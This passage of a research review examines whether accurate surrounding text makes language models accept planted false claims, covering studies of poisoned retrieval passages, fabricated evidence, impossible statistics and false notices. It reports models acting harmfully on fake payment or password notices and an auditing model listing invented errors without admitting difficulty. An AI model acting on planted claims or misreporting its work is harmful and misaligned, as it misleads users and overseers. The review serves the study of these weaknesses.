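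The order of the excerpts mattered more than their content. Models chose the first excerpt about 73% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of decisions when the authentic excerpt came first and in 36.7% when it came second. Based on order alone, these figures would have been about 73% and 27%, so reading the text improved accuracy by only about 10 points in either position.

| Alteration | Chose the altered guideline (%) |
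|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7 |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9 |
| Dose changed | 54.2 |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2 |
| False citation added | 39.3 |
| Marked as an archived version | 11.9 |

Models did best when a label showed that a version was out of date, and worst when a warning was missing. A missing warning is not quite a false statement, because everything left on the page can still be true. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 71.2% correct, against 57.4% for the others. Even the best of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right less than half the time when a warning was missing or a dose was wrong.

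The models' explanations suggest that they often missed the alteration. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent or saw no meaningful difference between them. Credibility transfer cannot explain why a model would prefer the altered version, since nearly all the accurate text appeared in both versions and supported them equally. It could still make a model less likely to scrutinise either one. To test that, Omar and colleagues would have needed altered guidelines with varying numbers of other errors.

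### Edited passages, and answers without them

Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (September 2026) varied how much of a model's input was false. Fasolino asked a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B questions about well-known subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower, and gave it three retrieved passages for each question. In some passages, Fasolino used simple rules to change a name or number or insert a negation. Many passages had nothing suitable to change, so Fasolino counted the edits actually made.

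The second column below covers only the questions that the model answered correctly with unedited passages, and gives the share it no longer answered correctly. The other columns cover all runs.

| Passages edited | Correct answers lost (%) | Repeated an edited detail (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

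When only one passage was edited, leaving two-thirds of the input untouched, the model repeated the false detail less often than when two were edited. If accurate text mainly made a nearby false detail more believable, the model should have repeated it more often with one edited passage. However, the untouched passages could also contain the correct answer and contradict the edited one. Fasolino's experiment therefore mixes two possible effects of accurate text, which can make a nearby false detail more believable or contradict it.

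The model repeated 15.2% of changed names and numbers but only 1.1% of inserted negations. Repeating a false detail did not always mean endorsing it, since 57.6% of the answers that repeated one also declined to commit.

Fasolino's controls show why repeating a claim is poor evidence of believing it here. The model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any passages and 77.6% with three unedited passages. With three true passages on unrelated topics, it declined every question, including those it had answered correctly without passages. The prompt with passages had told it to use only the passages. Under that instruction, a model would repeat the claim about cold milk or a stopped blood thinner even if it had little trust in the hospital.

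These figures come from one small model and 37 different questions, and the 95% interval for the 72% figure is wide, from 51.5% to 92%. A programming error in an earlier version that Fasolino published put one edited passage into the supposedly clean baseline. The corrected experiment has a clean baseline, which many studies of planted errors lack.

Two studies used larger sets of documents. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gave simulated agents ten search results at a time. The agents accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one result was fabricated and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that search for sources and write reports. These systems never reached the false conclusion without a misleading document, but on average they reached it 54.7% of the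 time with one and between 58% and 61% of the time with two to five.

In both studies, the first false document accounted for most of the effect. The genuine documents may have made it seem more credible, or it may have been persuasive simply because it was the only one that answered the question. In the first case, acceptance might be expected to fall as the share of false documents rose. It did not, but each extra false document also repeated the claim, which could look like independent confirmation and hide any loss of credibility.

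### Documents that are false throughout

Models can accept a false claim even without accurate text around it. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, found that documents arguing for a falsehood from beginning to end were effective at misleading models. They asked models 27 general health questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, with either no document or one document in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded.

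| Document supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Accurate web page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.9 |
| Web page with the wrong answer | 37.7 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 38.3 |
| Accurate page with its facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Text written to argue for the wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Llama 3 8B agreed with the consensus 81.6% of the time on its own, but 0.4% of the time after reading a text written to support the wrong answer. The far more capable GPT-5 did almost as badly. Models can therefore accept a false claim without accurate text around it, even when the claim contradicts what they would otherwise answer.

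The inverted pages did less harm than the purpose-written texts, but this doesn't show that accurate material protects a reader. An inverted page may still contain details that support the original conclusion, while a purpose-written text supports one answer throughout. The two kinds of text also differ in how directly they address the question. A fair test would use the same argument for the false answer in every document and vary only whether the unrelated statements are true.

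The models' prior knowledge made a large difference. On 22 questions about COVID-19, the purpose-written texts reduced Llama's agreement from 90.8% to 19.2% and GPT-5's from 86.3% to 31.1%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more thoroughly against misinformation about COVID-19 than about subjects such as duct tape for warts. A model may therefore accept a planted claim about an obscure treatment but reject one about a famous controversy in the same document.

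*The Facade of Truth* (2026) also measured how models judge the false claim by itself. GPT-5 rejected 99.6% of the easy claims and 95.3% of the hard ones when it saw them alone. After five rounds of fabricated evidence, those rates fell to 62.6% and 24.6%. The discharge-note study lacks this baseline. But the added text was evidence for the claim, so GPT-5 may have accepted the argument without forming any view of its source.

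### Off-topic text and false claims

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) come closest to testing whether unrelated surrounding text makes models more likely to accept a false claim. They asked five open-weight models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy, first alone and then after a passage about some other activity. The passages neither stated the claims nor discussed wind turbines. Average acceptance still rose from 13.7% to 28.2%, and it rose in all five models. Acceptance of nine true claims rose only from 88.6% to 88.8%, though it had less room to rise.

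The passages were less neutral than "off-topic" suggests. One false claim was that a wind turbine's gearbox oil needs changing every 500 hours, and the example passage described a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete changes of lubricant. A model might reasonably treat the sawmill gearbox as weak evidence about the turbine gearbox without trusting the passage's writer, who in any case had not made the claim about turbines.

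Another of their experiments suggests a simpler possibility, that mentioning something can make a model more likely to select it, whether the text praises or criticises it. Models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of the wrong product raised the chance of choosing it by 19.2 points when they praised its packaging or other irrelevant features, and by 17.1 points when they criticised such features.

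Zheng and colleagues tested larger closed models only on everyday decisions without a single right answer, such as whether to check something again before going ahead. Irrelevant accounts of failures made GPT-5.6 Sol choose the less cautious option about 50 percentage points less often. Newer models are therefore still sensitive to irrelevant text, but the study didn't test whether such text makes them accept false claims.

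*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on factual questions with no added context, after true statements, and after false statements. Accuracy fell after both kinds of statement, but it fell further after false ones, with Llama 3.1 8B dropping from 79.4% to 22.4%. Even placing the model's own earlier answer in the context lowered accuracy. However, the study measured the models' answers, not whether they believed a further claim from the same source. A model that has just read several false statements may produce another by continuing the pattern, without trusting their author.

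### The same sentence in four settings

A direct test of credibility transfer would put the same target sentence in several versions of a document and vary only whether the surrounding statements are true. Guan did something similar with forecasters' records, but showed the model the outcomes. The design below is original. Its target sentence is always "She stopped taking her blood thinner a week before admission", and the hospital's name and the note's style never change.

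| Surrounding statements | Example | What the setting provides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the hospital's name | Belief without any surrounding claims |
| True and checkable | Height 1.70 m, weight 62 kg, body mass index 21.5 | Evidence that the source is accurate |
| False and checkable | Height 1.70 m, weight 62 kg, body mass index 27 | Evidence that the source makes mistakes |
| Uncheckable | Her daughter visited on the second evening | The same amount of text, without evidence of accuracy |

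Let *B* be the model's average belief in the target sentence in each setting. *B*(true) − *B*(uncheckable) measures the credibility that accurate statements add, and *B*(uncheckable) − *B*(false) measures the credibility that mistakes remove. *B*(uncheckable) − *B*(none) measures the effect of presenting the sentence in a full note rather than alone.

Leaving out the uncheckable version could be badly misleading. Suppose belief in the sentence were 30% when it appeared alone, 46% among true statements, 45% among uncheckable ones and 25% among false ones. Accuracy would have added one point and errors would have removed 20, the same lopsided pattern as in Collins and colleagues' nurse experiment. Comparing only the true and false versions would show a 21-point difference, which looks like strong credibility transfer. Comparing the true version with the sentence alone would also mislead, because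 15 of the 16 points would come from the note being longer.

The experiment would also need to establish that the model recognises which statements are true and which are false. If it never calculates the body mass index, it can't tell the second version from the third. Asking about each surrounding statement separately would help, but a model can catch an error in isolation and still miss it in a document. An experimenter could run a more relevant check by asking the model, after recording its belief in the target, whether it noticed the errors while reading the whole note.

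Repeating a claim doesn't show that the model believes it. A model asked to summarise the note could simply copy the claim, and false statements in the note might lead it to produce more of them. It would be better to ask the model how likely the target claim is to be true, without telling it to answer only from the note or to look for mistakes. A second run could ask for a summary, to test whether a loss of belief affects what a physician would read.

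There is some reason to expect that errors elsewhere in a document affect whether a model believes the target claim. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that, in a collection of news articles, pairs of false event mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that had learned this pattern could reasonably lower its belief in the target after detecting an error. It is harder to guess whether a run of accurate statements would raise that belief, especially if the model already treats hospitals as reliable.

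With four settings, the experiment would need about 6,400 responses per model, compared with the 3.4 million prompts in the discharge-note study. If about half of the responses accept the target, roughly 1,600 responses per setting give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two settings at the usual 5% significance level. This calculation treats the responses as independent, so the experiment would need many different target sentences. Asking about the same blood thinner 1,600 times would mostly show how models judge that one sentence.

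## Errors that models catch in isolation and miss in context

When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. They miss the error because they are focused on answering the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for a similar lapse in language models, in which a model answers a question incorrectly even though it can answer an equivalent one correctly.

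A model might accept the false statement in the discharge note in the same way, without considering whether the patient really stopped her blood thinner. In that case, it has no belief about the claim that the other nineteen statements could strengthen.

Neglect and credibility transfer can produce the same acceptance rate. Let *q* be the probability that a model examines a claim and *a* the probability that it accepts the claim after examining it. If the model always repeats claims it does not examine, it accepts the claim with probability 1 − *q* + *qa*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts a certain false claim 20% of the time when it examines it. When a user asks about that claim alone, *q* is 1, so acceptance is 20%. When the model writes a summary and examines only a quarter of the claims, acceptance rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 80%, although its judgment of the claim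 has not changed. Credibility transfer could produce the same 80% by raising *a* to 0.8 while *q* stayed at 1.

If the surrounding statements were false, acceptance should fall under credibility transfer but stay at 80% under neglect. Accurate text could also make a model less likely to check the next claim, which falls between the two explanations. The surrounding accuracy would then raise acceptance, so this amounts to credibility transfer even though the model never weighed the claim.

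A model may skip the check because nothing seems to be missing. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added an unsupported premise to school arithmetic problems. Some premises supplied a number the model could use, such as the price at which Wendi sells each item, while others were useless, such as Wendi's birth in Ohio. In one example, a model given the useless premise pointed out that the problem contained no financial information. Given a usable price, the same model did not question its source. This does not show that models would miss an unsupported premise if asked to check for one, and arithmetic problems can include invented prices. But the blood-thinner statement also supplies exactly what the physician's question needs, so a model may accept it for the same reason.

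### Impossible statistics in a group chat

*Trust, but Don't Verify*, which Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley of Amazon published in June 2026, tests whether models use an ability they have. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, the model has to give an investment firm a single estimate of the share of customers a start-up keeps. A senior partner and one of the start-up's customers say 45%, a bank says 48%, and the firm's own analyst says 75%.

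The analyst's message comes in six versions. The first gives only the figure. The second adds a plausible method, using 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, and the third adds both that method and a believable 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The fourth keeps the method but narrows the interval to between 74.97% and 75.03%, which would require data on about eight million accounts. The last two replace the method with jargon that doesn't suit the task, one with statistics and one without.

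Two other scenarios contain flaws that are harder to spot. In the first, about the return on advertising, the impossible figure is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce so strong a result. The analyst's experiment splits 14 regions into two groups of seven, which can be done in 3,432 ways. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. In the second, about how common a disease is, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between data sources too noisy for a correlation above about 0.75.

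Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's pull as (*ŷ* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is now the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other three. A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In the start-up example *c* is 46%, so a model that answered 66% would score 20/29, or 0.69.

When the analyst appeared alone, average scores across the three scenarios were similar for valid and impossible statistics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 had the largest difference, 0.58 against 0.48. Both kinds of statistics moved the models further than the description of the method alone, and the impossible ones produced about 74% of the additional movement that the valid ones did. Unsuitable jargon had almost no effect, so the models did not respond to just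 any technical language.

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could recognise the flaws by showing them the analyst's message alone and asking for a statistical review. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Opus, for example, calculated that the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. It seems able to recognise the flaw, though a full test would also count how often a model calls a valid interval too narrow.

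The table compares the two tests. The influence columns show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, which would be 25% if all four counted equally. The figures are averages, calculated for this report, of the paper's results for the six models.

| Scenario | Reviews naming the flaw (%) | Influence without statistics (%) | With valid statistics (%) | With impossible statistics (%) |
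|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention (interval) | 99 | 42 | 60 | 47 |
| Disease prevalence (correlation) | 78 | 65 | 74 | 79 |
| Return on advertising (p-value) | 8 | 64 | 77 | 79 |

The impossible interval, which appears only in the retention scenario, raised the analyst's influence by 5 points, compared with 18 for the valid interval. Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same weight as when the message contained no statistics. The models therefore applied much of their ability to detect this flaw, although a reader might reasonably go further and trust an analyst who reports an impossible number less than one who reports none.

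In the advertising scenario, the models treated impossible and valid statistics alike, but they rarely recognised the flaw even when reviewing it alone. The disease prevalence scenario gives the best evidence that models can recognise a flaw in isolation and fail to use that ability in context. Five of the six models named the flaw in 75% to 97% of reviews (GPT-5.4 did so in 20%), yet all six gave the analyst more weight when the correlation was impossible than when it was valid. A real correlation of 0.97 would be more impressive than the valid version's 0.71, so the models seem to have accepted the impossible figure as genuine.

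### Noticing a flaw and trusting the analyst anyway

A precise number might pull a model's estimate towards it even if the model does not trust the person who gave it. To test this, Pradhan and Goley stopped asking for an estimate and instead asked which source the model would rely on most or, in separate trials, least. When the analyst's claim included impossible statistics, the models named the analyst as most credible in 76% to 100% of trials and as least credible in at most 10%. When the analyst gave the claim without statistics, they named the analyst as most credible in only 7% to 36% of trials.

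The appeal of precise numbers can't fully explain the models' preference for the analyst. Most of that preference came from the description of the method. When the description included no statistics, the models still chose the analyst in 62% to 98% of trials. Adding impossible statistics lowered Opus's rate from 97% to 84%.

The written reasoning, available for five of the six models, also provides mixed evidence of neglect. The models expressed doubt about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, depending on the model, and expressed doubt much less often in the other two scenarios. When they doubted the interval, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. In one trial Sonnet wrote "Something seems off" and then gave the analyst's figure "significant weight". Neglect can't explain such cases, because the reasoning had identified a problem. The good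 method seems to have outweighed the bad number, which is a form of source trust based on how the analysis sounded. The trials without expressed doubt fit neglect better, but a model may detect a problem without writing it down.

Asking models to check the statistics helped some of them, but a general instruction to think critically changed little. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the analyst's pull on Opus from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, and from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. That seems too harsh for Opus, which had been swayed about equally by both and was now swayed clearly more by the valid ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen and OLMo, though, even a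 checklist of flaws to look for did not reduce the pull of impossible statistics by more than 0.01.

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo with probes, which are simple classifiers. When the models saw a message alone, a probe trained to separate valid from impossible statistics in one scenario usually worked in another, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the group chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. This suggests that the models did not carry out a general validity check while combining sources. But a probe trained and tested on the retention chats alone scored 0.995 in OLMo, so that model's internal activity did differ when the interval was impossible, perhaps only because of the interval's unusual digits.

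None of these comparisons varied whether the rest of the analyst's message was true. The sample size and method were the same in the valid and impossible versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether accurate detail made the false number more believable. It does show that a plausible account of how someone reached a figure can outweigh a visible fault in the figure. A discharge note that explained how the doctor learned about the blood thinner might gain trust in the same way, even if the explanation were wrong.

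### The same falsehood in two requests

A model may also fail to challenge a false statement with no other text around it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) gave seven models false statements made from multiple-choice exam questions, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam asked for related search terms or study resources, and in a third, a professor asked for academic papers.

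The researchers define the *pushback gap* as the drop in the share of replies that object to the statement when the user asks for resources instead of a verdict. The gap varied between models and was smallest for the two Qwen 3.5 models. Models still objected in 65.3% of replies to requests for resources, so they did not simply stop evaluating statements when given another task.

The statement is the same and stands alone, so surrounding accurate claims can't explain the gap. Many false claims planted in documents could go unchallenged for the same reason. Like the student, a physician who asks for a summary of the note may not hear about a problem that the model would report if asked. However, the experiment measures whether models object to the statement, not whether they believe it. A model might recognise the falsehood and not mention it because the student asked for something else.

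Forcing a model to begin its reply with "Wait a minute" made it object more often. In English, some models then objected as often as they did when the user asked directly whether a statement was true. The phrase contains no information about the subject, so these models must already have known enough to object. But some of the increase came from objections to true statements.

Models also objected less when the student attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. The task was the same in both cases, so its demands can't explain the difference. The textbook's authority may have made the statement more believable, or made the models less likely to check it. The models may also have assumed that the examiner would want the textbook's answer. A hospital's name could discourage objections to a note in any of these ways.

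Readers may not recognize a statement as inaccurate even when a model objects to it. Replies to requests for resources averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the objection. In a test where 300 people read such replies, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time when the reply explicitly called it wrong, and 28.7% of the time when the objection was indirect, such as calling the statement an oversimplification.

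### When finding errors is the whole task

If models missed errors only through neglect, a model asked only to look for errors should find most of those it can recognise. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested this in September with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and real academic papers. They planted three errors in each paper: a misspelling, a reversal such as "deteriorations" for "improvements", and an absurdity such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain".

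When given one to seven papers at a time, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurdities, 6 of 12 reversals and 6 of 12 misspellings. These samples are too small to show that absurdities are easier to find, though they ought to be. If absurdities and reversals were equally easy to find, chance would still produce a gap this large about 40% of the time. The absurdities were also repetitive: "dolphin choir" accounted for 37 of the 60 in the full test.

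| Papers given at once | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

Gemini's performance collapsed when it received eight papers at once. It listed invented absurdities such as a "telepathic squirrel" and did not report any difficulty. One more paper should hardly make such a difference, since Gemini had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. It had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so it may have failed to open many of them. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of overload and failed fetching. They also tested only one model and scored one run of each condition.

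*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 errors in scientific manuscripts. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the manuscript. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the reversed trends. The models therefore missed some of the errors because they did not check for them, but these older models still missed nearly four in five when told to verify the manuscript.

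These results suggest that plausibility itself helps a false claim among true ones escape detection to some extent. A reversed finding uses the right vocabulary and appears where a reader expects a finding. But accurate surroundings could also help a careful reader catch the error, because a paper that describes improvements on every other page contradicts the one sentence that reports deteriorations. Nothing else in the note contradicts the blood-thinner statement, so even a model told to audit the note might not detect a problem.

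### Examined and still believed

*The Facade of Truth* (January 2026) rules out neglect as an explanation by asking models directly to rate a false claim's credibility from 1 to 5. The researchers then add invented evidence for the claim. One model drafts the evidence, a second looks for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrites the text to remove those conflicts.

Across the models tested, this evidence raised the average belief score by 93.0%. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's score was 1.94 without evidence, 1.72 with the first drafts of the evidence, and 3.91 after three rounds of rewriting. The evidence became persuasive only once it no longer contained anything the model could recognise as false.

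Asking a direct question may not solve the problem. But the invented evidence supported the claim itself, whereas the patient's age and blood results are irrelevant to whether she stopped her blood thinner.

A more relevant comparison in the same study is between easy claims, which were outright falsehoods, and medium claims, which mixed accurate context with fabricated details. Before seeing any evidence, every model gave the medium claims higher belief scores, by about half to three-quarters of a point. The accurate context may have made the fabricated details more credible. However, the easy claims also contradicted well-known facts more openly, and a model scoring a partly true passage as a whole may be crediting the true part.

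### New falsehoods and old ones

Familiarity may also help models reject false claims. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) compared archived claims that fact-checkers had rated false with stories that language models had written about recent events. On a credibility scale from 1 to 7, models rated genuine news 2.09 to 2.43 points higher than the archived false claims, but genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher than the new stories.

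Most of the new stories in this comparison appear to have been true. Annotators checked 150 of them and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The program that selected the stories had looked for credible, shareable text, and much of what it chose was credible because it was true. The models may therefore have been right to rate the stories almost as highly as genuine information. The comparison can't show that models believe new falsehoods more readily than familiar ones, or how they would treat a new falsehood surrounded by true details.

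For their second experiment, Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or announcements of a changed schedule, and gave five models simulated tools for acting on them. Each model first rated a notice's credibility and was then asked to act on it. Even when they had rated a notice 3 or lower, the models took the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time.

When the researchers left out the rating question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Being asked to judge the notice had made the models more careful, as neglect would predict. The rise was 27 points for notices requesting payments or passwords, which often resembled familiar scams, but only 7 points for notices about schedules, places and procedures, which the models couldn't check. A physician might therefore get a more cautious summary by first asking the model how credible the note is,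 though this might make little difference to how the model treats the blood-thinner statement, which is more like a changed schedule than a scam.

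## How training could make trust spread across a text

Asking a model to rate a note's credibility assumes that it can judge a text as a whole. Developers first train language models to predict the next word of existing text, without labelling which statements are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (October 2025), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues suggest why a model might learn to track truth anyway. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* holds that true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the earth is flat. A model that recognises the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better.

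### What one hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues test the idea on artificial data. Each training example has four parts, *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are their attributes, such as "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). A variable *T*, hidden from the model, determines whether the example is truthful. With probability ρ, *T* is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, *T* is 0 and both attributes are random.

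Suppose the model has memorised every correct attribute and now has to predict *y′*. If it ignores *T*, it can do no better than give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. If it knows *T*, it can be certain of the correct attribute in truthful examples and spread its guesses evenly in the others. With many possible attributes, knowing *T* lowers the model's average prediction loss by

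H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

If 80% of examples are truthful, the gain is 0.72 bits per example. It peaks at 1 bit when half are truthful and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are. The model can achieve this gain because a random attribute is rarely the right one, so the first pair reveals *T*.

These data reward credibility transfer as strongly as any data could. Because *T* governs both pairs, if one statement is true, the next almost certainly is too. Strategic sources and texts with nineteen true statements and one false one would almost never occur, so a model trained on these data could not learn to be cautious about either. Real documents mix truth and error, so the truth of one statement is weaker evidence for the truth of the next.

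### Facts first, truth later

The simplest network in the study has a single attention layer, and Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how it uses the first pair. The network combines what it has stored about *x* with the attribute it has just read. The two largely cancel if the attribute is correct, but both remain if it is wrong. The network then rescales its internal state to a fixed length, a standard step in language models called layer normalisation. After a correct pair, little is left over, so the stored answer for *x′* takes up more of the rescaled state and the network predicts it confidently. After a wrong pair, the stored answer for *x′* takes up less of the state and ends up tied with the correct answer for *x*.

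A version in which every part of the network could learn, trained with 512 subjects and 99% truthful examples, memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage it gave the correct *y′* a probability near 1 even when the first pair was wrong, so it was ignoring the context. A signal separating true from false examples appeared in its internal state only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to lower its confidence in the memorised answer after a wrong first pair.

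The signal still emerged, though more slowly, when 99.9% of examples were truthful and the gain from knowing *T* was only about 0.01 bits. Small networks went through the same phases when trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. However, no example in either experiment mixed truth and falsehood.

### Two false sentences before a fact

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model behaves similarly, using Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024. They gave it sentences about which language a person speaks and measured the probability it assigned to the correct final word. The correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

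The hypothesis predicts this drop, but a simpler explanation is that the model continues a pattern of wrong answers. Comparing false context with true context also doesn't show whether the true sentences raised accuracy or the false ones lowered it. In the sentence-level entrainment experiments described earlier, accuracy fell even after true statements, which suggests that the false ones cause most of the gap.

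In a second experiment, the researchers changed Llama's internal state. A simple classifier could use this state to distinguish true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The researchers subtracted the average state for false sentences from the average for true ones, and added three times the difference to the model's state at layer 11. This technique, called steering, tended to make the correct word more likely, even after false sentences.

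Steering shows that this direction in the model's internal state can affect its answers. It is weaker evidence that false sentences cause errors by shifting the state the opposite way along this direction, since steering towards "true" might reduce errors whatever their cause. A better test would be to block the direction while the model reads the false sentences. If the sentences then caused no errors, they would normally be acting through this direction.

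### Facts the model knows and facts it cannot know

A truthful context strengthens the toy network's own stored answer, rather than making the network treat whatever comes next as true.

Suppose the discharge note contained nineteen true statements followed by the false claim that metformin is a blood thinner. A model trained on medical text has a stored answer about metformin. If it works like the toy network, the true statements should make it more confident in that answer and so more likely to reject the false claim, which is the reverse of credibility transfer.

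The model has no stored answer about whether this patient stopped her blood thinner. The context might decide the matter only in cases like this, because a model that has classified the note as truthful has no stored answer that conflicts with the claim. This is an inference from the toy network, and Ravfogel and colleagues do not test it. Every subject in their data has an attribute for the network to memorise, and the network predicts attributes without having to accept or reject a claim.

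One reason to doubt the inference is that knowing *T* doesn't help the model predict *y′* if it has never learned the correct attribute for *x′*. Every attribute then looks equally likely to the model, whether the example is truthful or random. Training of this kind therefore gives no direct reward for applying the truth signal to unfamiliar claims. It could reward this indirectly if later text depends on the claim. For example, a patient who really had stopped her blood thinner could go to surgery sooner, so a model that believed an accurate note would better predict what the note said about the operation.

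The four-setting experiment proposed earlier could test this with two target claims, one about metformin and one about the patient. If the toy mechanism is operating, accurate surrounding text should lower acceptance of the metformin claim. It should raise acceptance of the patient claim only if the inference about unfamiliar claims is also right. If it raised acceptance of both, some other mechanism would have to be responsible.

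### Do true statements really keep company?

The hypothesis also requires true and false statements to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues look for this in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators labelled each event mentioned. They kept 71,274 mentions with a definite label, of which 2.09% were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both mentions would be certain-false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09%, the doubling mentioned earlier.

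The trouble is that the labels in *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) record whether a text presents an event as having happened, rather than whether it actually happened. Annotators were told to judge each event from the text alone. For events presented as not having happened, they also had to mark the words that showed this. Suppose a discharge note correctly says that the patient did not fall again in hospital, but mistakenly says that she stopped taking her blood thinner. The fall would be labelled certain-false, and stopping the blood thinner would be labelled certain-true because the note presents it as fact.

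The clustering therefore shows that an article that denies one event is more likely to deny another. An entirely accurate article about a cancelled concert tour would do this. Testing whether false claims also cluster would require documents in which someone had checked each statement against outside evidence.

Even if these numbers are taken at face value, a model that learned the pattern in them would have some reason to distrust a text after an error but almost no reason to trust it more after a run of accuracy. By this report's own rough calculation, one certain-false mention raises the chance that another mention in the same article is certain-false from 2.1% to about 4.3%, while one certain-true mention lowers it only to 2.04%. If rates vary between articles according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for such data, nineteen certain-true mentions in a row would lower it to about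 1.5%.

The hypothesis may still be right, since conspiracy sites make more false claims than encyclopaedias do. But nobody has shown how strong the pattern is within ordinary documents, where most errors are probably isolated mistakes.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

An older explanation comes from *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that training text comes from many sources, and that the truthful ones share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can then group these sources into a truthful *persona*. When given a new text, it infers which persona is writing and continues as that persona would.

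The first evidence comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A simple classifier that used only Alpaca's internal state as it processed a question could predict, with up to about 70% accuracy, whether the model would answer truthfully. The question's wording seems to have influenced the truthfulness of the answer before the model began producing it.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on either true or false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and tested it on unrelated questions. On an automatic measure, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% after training on true answers and fell to 10% after training on false ones. The table gives human ratings and results from a separate set of misconceptions.

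| Fine-tuning | Truthful on new TruthfulQA questions (%) | Truthful on other misconceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 15.2 | 45.3 |

Learning a true answer about blood types gives a model no information about the weather, so something more general than facts must have carried over. Part of it may have been superficial, since Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain false assumptions and that "no" is often the right answer. Only untruthfulness clearly spread beyond the original test. On the other misconceptions, training on false answers removed 24 points, while training on true answers added 5, which is within the margin of error of about 11.

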